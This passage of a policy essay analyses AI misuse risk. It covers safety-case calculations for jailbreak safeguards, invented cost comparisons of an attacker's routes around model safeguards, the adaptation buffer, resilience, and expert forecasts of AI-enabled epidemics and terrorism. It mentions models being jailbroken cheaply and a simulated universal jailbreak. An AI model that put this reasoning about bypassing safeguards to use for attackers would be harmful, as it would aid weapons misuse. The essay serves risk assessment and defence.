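The yearly risk is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success. Subtracting the yearly risk without the model gives the risk the model adds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year start a 20-day project (100 requests at five a day). Half would persist for 20 days, and each person who finishes has a 2% chance of success. An unguarded model would lead to one successful attack a year, compared with 0.1 if the model did not exist. If safeguards add 40 days and only 10 of the 100 people would persist for 60, successful attacks fall to 0.2 a year, which cuts the added risk from 0.9 attacks to 0.1. But if 40 of the 100 would persist for 60 days, there would be 0.8 successful attacks a year, and the safeguards would remove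 less than a quarter of the added risk, even though the red team's measurements would be the same.

AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would add little time to the projects in this calculation. Clymer and colleagues count only projects that take more than two weeks. If two weeks contain 80 working hours, seven more hours would lengthen the shortest project by less than a tenth.

### What the safety case leaves out

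The persistence figures matter most in the example, and they are the hardest to check, because few people have been observed attempting such crimes. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic figures to allow for the uncertainty, but then the calculation may raise so many false alarms that people stop taking it seriously.

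The safety case also depends on quick repairs. The imaginary developer keeps its red team working after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice, and retrains its safeguards on known attacks every 24 hours. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the risk took about three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

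A month is much too long for some cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated Zero Energy network. Clymer and colleagues treat such fast harms as an open question and say their argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests.

They also assume that the number of attempts stays the same after a jailbreak becomes public, although news of an easy method could attract more people. They model attackers as novices with less than $30,000, so a rich or expert group needs a separate calculation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers classify possible attackers by several attributes before releasing a model. This is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer that underestimates the attackers cannot withdraw the weights.

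Developers also cannot include a danger in their risk calculations if nobody has thought of it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main limitation of current estimates of catastrophic AI harm, and say that analysts make it worse by judging future risks only from past experience. They suggest first inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios, then using insurance methods to estimate how likely each one is and the losses it would cause. This should produce a longer list of dangers, but the probabilities of events that have never happened would still be guesses.

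Risk estimates also depend on whether the "no model" baseline includes other companies' models. If it does, two developers with equally poor safeguards could each show that their own model adds almost no risk, because the other's would be available anyway. If it doesn't, a developer could take credit for stopping an attacker who switched to another company's model.

### The cheapest of three routes

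Timm and colleagues warn that attackers blocked by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another, so the effect of better safeguards depends on which other models attackers can use. Suppose an attacker needs an ability and can get it from a well-protected model, a poorly protected one, or an open-weight model that will offer it in six months. Each month of waiting costs the attacker $5,000. This figure and all those below are invented.

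| Route | Bypass | Running the model | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-protected model, before improvement | $500 | $1,000 | – | $1,500 |
| Well-protected model, after a 40-fold rise in bypass cost | $20,000 | $1,000 | – | $21,000 |
| Poorly protected model | $700 | $1,000 | – | $1,700 |
| Open-weight model in six months | – | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |

The attacker also has to spend $10,000 on work the model can't do, whichever route is cheapest. The 40-fold rise then has very different effects on the cost of the whole attack:

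| Situation | Cost before | Cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poorly protected model has the ability | $11,500 | $11,700 | 2% |
| It doesn't, and the open-weight model is six months away | $11,500 | $31,000 | 170% |
| It doesn't, and the open-weight model is one month away | $11,500 | $17,000 | 48% |
| It doesn't, the open-weight model is six months away, and the other work costs $1 million | $1,001,500 | $1,021,000 | 2% |

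Better safeguards can raise an attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest route. Even in the second situation, raising the bypass cost above $31,000 would have no further effect, because the attacker would do better to wait. The last row shows that safeguards also do little to deter someone who can bypass them with a small part of their budget.

FAR.AI could jailbreak both Grok and Gemini cheaply, so if those models were capable enough to help with chemical weapons or explosives, the risk from such help in mid-2026 resembled the first situation. Advanced hacking was closer to the second situation until Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. A biological attack may be closer to the last situation, because so much of the work is done in the laboratory.

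Real attackers don't compare prices this carefully, and money is a poor measure of difficulty for someone who lacks the skill to bypass the safeguards however much they spend. Including the risk of a ban or arrest in the calculation would also make the open-weight route more attractive. The example suggests that safeguards on the best model matter most while no other model has the same dangerous ability.

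### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why that period, the adaptation buffer, ends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. As an invented example, if matching an ability costs $100 million at first and the cost falls tenfold each year, it will cost $100,000 after three years.

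Misuse depends on fixed levels of ability, so a model that can help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous when a better one appears. Toner compares a permanent ban on such models to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where making one took less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She therefore rejects the permanent restrictions that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed, though she supports measures that delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

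Safeguards are one such measure. If they hold, the buffer lasts until attackers can get the ability cheaply another way. An easy jailbreak on the day a model is released eliminates the buffer by giving attackers the ability immediately. Toner adds that people can also gain time by predicting a dangerous ability before it arrives and preparing earlier.

During the buffer, infrastructure companies could improve their security, and software makers could build the newest models into defensive tools. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks faster and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations.

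However, people may not use the time. The work usually falls to hospitals, water companies and governments rather than the AI company that creates the delay, and they may not know how little time they have. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short or the changes too difficult, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking.

In the few months before open-weight models catch up, a software company can repair many flaws, but a hospital is unlikely to replace its old equipment, and a government can't build a new vaccine industry. Toner wrote that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate was less than one year for models in general, so her estimate may have been too long.

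Cybersecurity defenders have used some of the time, for example to find and patch the PHP flaws. Progress in biology is less clear. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Guerra, in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (September 2026), was still urging governments and companies to build layered defences while there was time.

### Resilience, and the harms it may not stop

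Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and institutions to determine how fast it affects the world, which means institutional reform can change the outcome.

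*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. It argues that restricting access is brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It warns that if governments don't invest in resilience now, they may later have to take emergency measures that are harsher and less effective.

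The three-route example supports this. If better defences add $20,000 to the cost of the work an attacker has to do without the model, the whole attack costs $20,000 more, whichever model the attacker uses. Clymer and colleagues likewise note that resilience would lower the chance of success or the damage per success in their calculation.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an earlier academic paper by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, argues for resilience, which it treats as society's capacity to adapt. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which explains their framework, distinguishes between avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm and remedying what follows. It gives the example of an AI system that largely automates personalised scam emails. Police could deter the scammers, email filters could catch the messages, and banks could repay the victims.

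The main objection to relying on adaptation is that some harms leave little time for defence or cannot be undone. Nobody can reverse deaths in an epidemic the way a bank can refund stolen money. Even if preparation halved the toll of an epidemic that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, 50,000 would still die. A fast cyberattack may be over before the victim notices. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

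AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* treats limiting access as the main way to reduce biological risk. Only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, and none has wanted to start a pandemic. The article argues that if AI gives the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. It proposes trusted access for people with a genuine need.

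The increase is probably smaller than that estimate, given how little models helped novices in the Active Site laboratory. But even a small rise in the number of capable people could matter if one of them wanted to cause an epidemic.

Safeguards and resilience work best together, because safeguards can provide some of the time needed to build resilience. The case for relying mainly on resilience is stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair flaws and restore systems, than for an epidemic that could kill many people before a vaccine is ready.

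### What experts expected for epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how much AI could increase the risk of an epidemic. The participants first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether or not AI played a part, and then estimated it again under various assumptions.

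The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

| Assumption | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

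An annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, while 1.5% adds up to about 14%. If the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year.

In the influenza scenario, safeguards and screening together removed about nine-tenths of the increase. But the experts assumed that classifiers were good, that frontier models were closed, and that major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA and similar materials to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% therefore isn't an estimate of what AI companies' safeguards could achieve alone. It also doesn't describe late 2026, when capable open-weight models are available to download.

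Most of the survey's participants expected AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, strong performance on long questions about making biological threats.

Taken literally, the survey therefore implies that the experts' estimate should rise to 1.5%. However, the experts may have assumed that a model with such a high score would also be very useful in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, novices who had o3 and other models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. Although AI passed the test sooner than the experts expected, a high score may imply less danger than they thought. The 1.25% estimate applied only if half of non-experts succeeded at making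 influenza virus, and nothing in the trial suggests that AI had reached this point.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 100 experts, also covers biological risk. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the review, AI's relationship to biological research has changed fundamentally since the 2025 edition. The review came out by early February 2026, before AI's hacking ability jumped that spring, so its account of cyber risk is out of date.

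### Predictions about a first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and his co-authors imagine that an attack has happened and consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur.

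A "major" attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some AI laws. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper says such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

The three-route example would suggest this prediction. But after an attack, almost any closed model that had helped would look poorly protected, so a fair test would use a rating from before the attack, such as the model's position on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The prediction would fail if the attackers had used one of the models rated best protected.

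Some terrorism researchers doubt that advanced AI will appeal to terrorists. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable, adaptable tools, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. But Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's paper.

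Both could be right. Boko Haram's use of AI shows that terrorists have adopted it, not that it has made them capable of a biological attack. But terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable tools is less reassuring as AI becomes cheaper and more reliable.

Forecasts of much larger disasters are even harder to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares estimates by human experts and four leading AI models of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The estimates cover both misuse and AI acting against human wishes.

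| By the end of | Human experts | Median of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July, but success on questions with known answers is limited evidence that a model can predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

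In September 2026, the same four models also gave a median forecast that the best score on Epoch AI's general capability index would reach 176 by March 2027. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 174, up from the previous record of 169. When the four forecasting models assumed faster progress than they expected, their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by about 40%.
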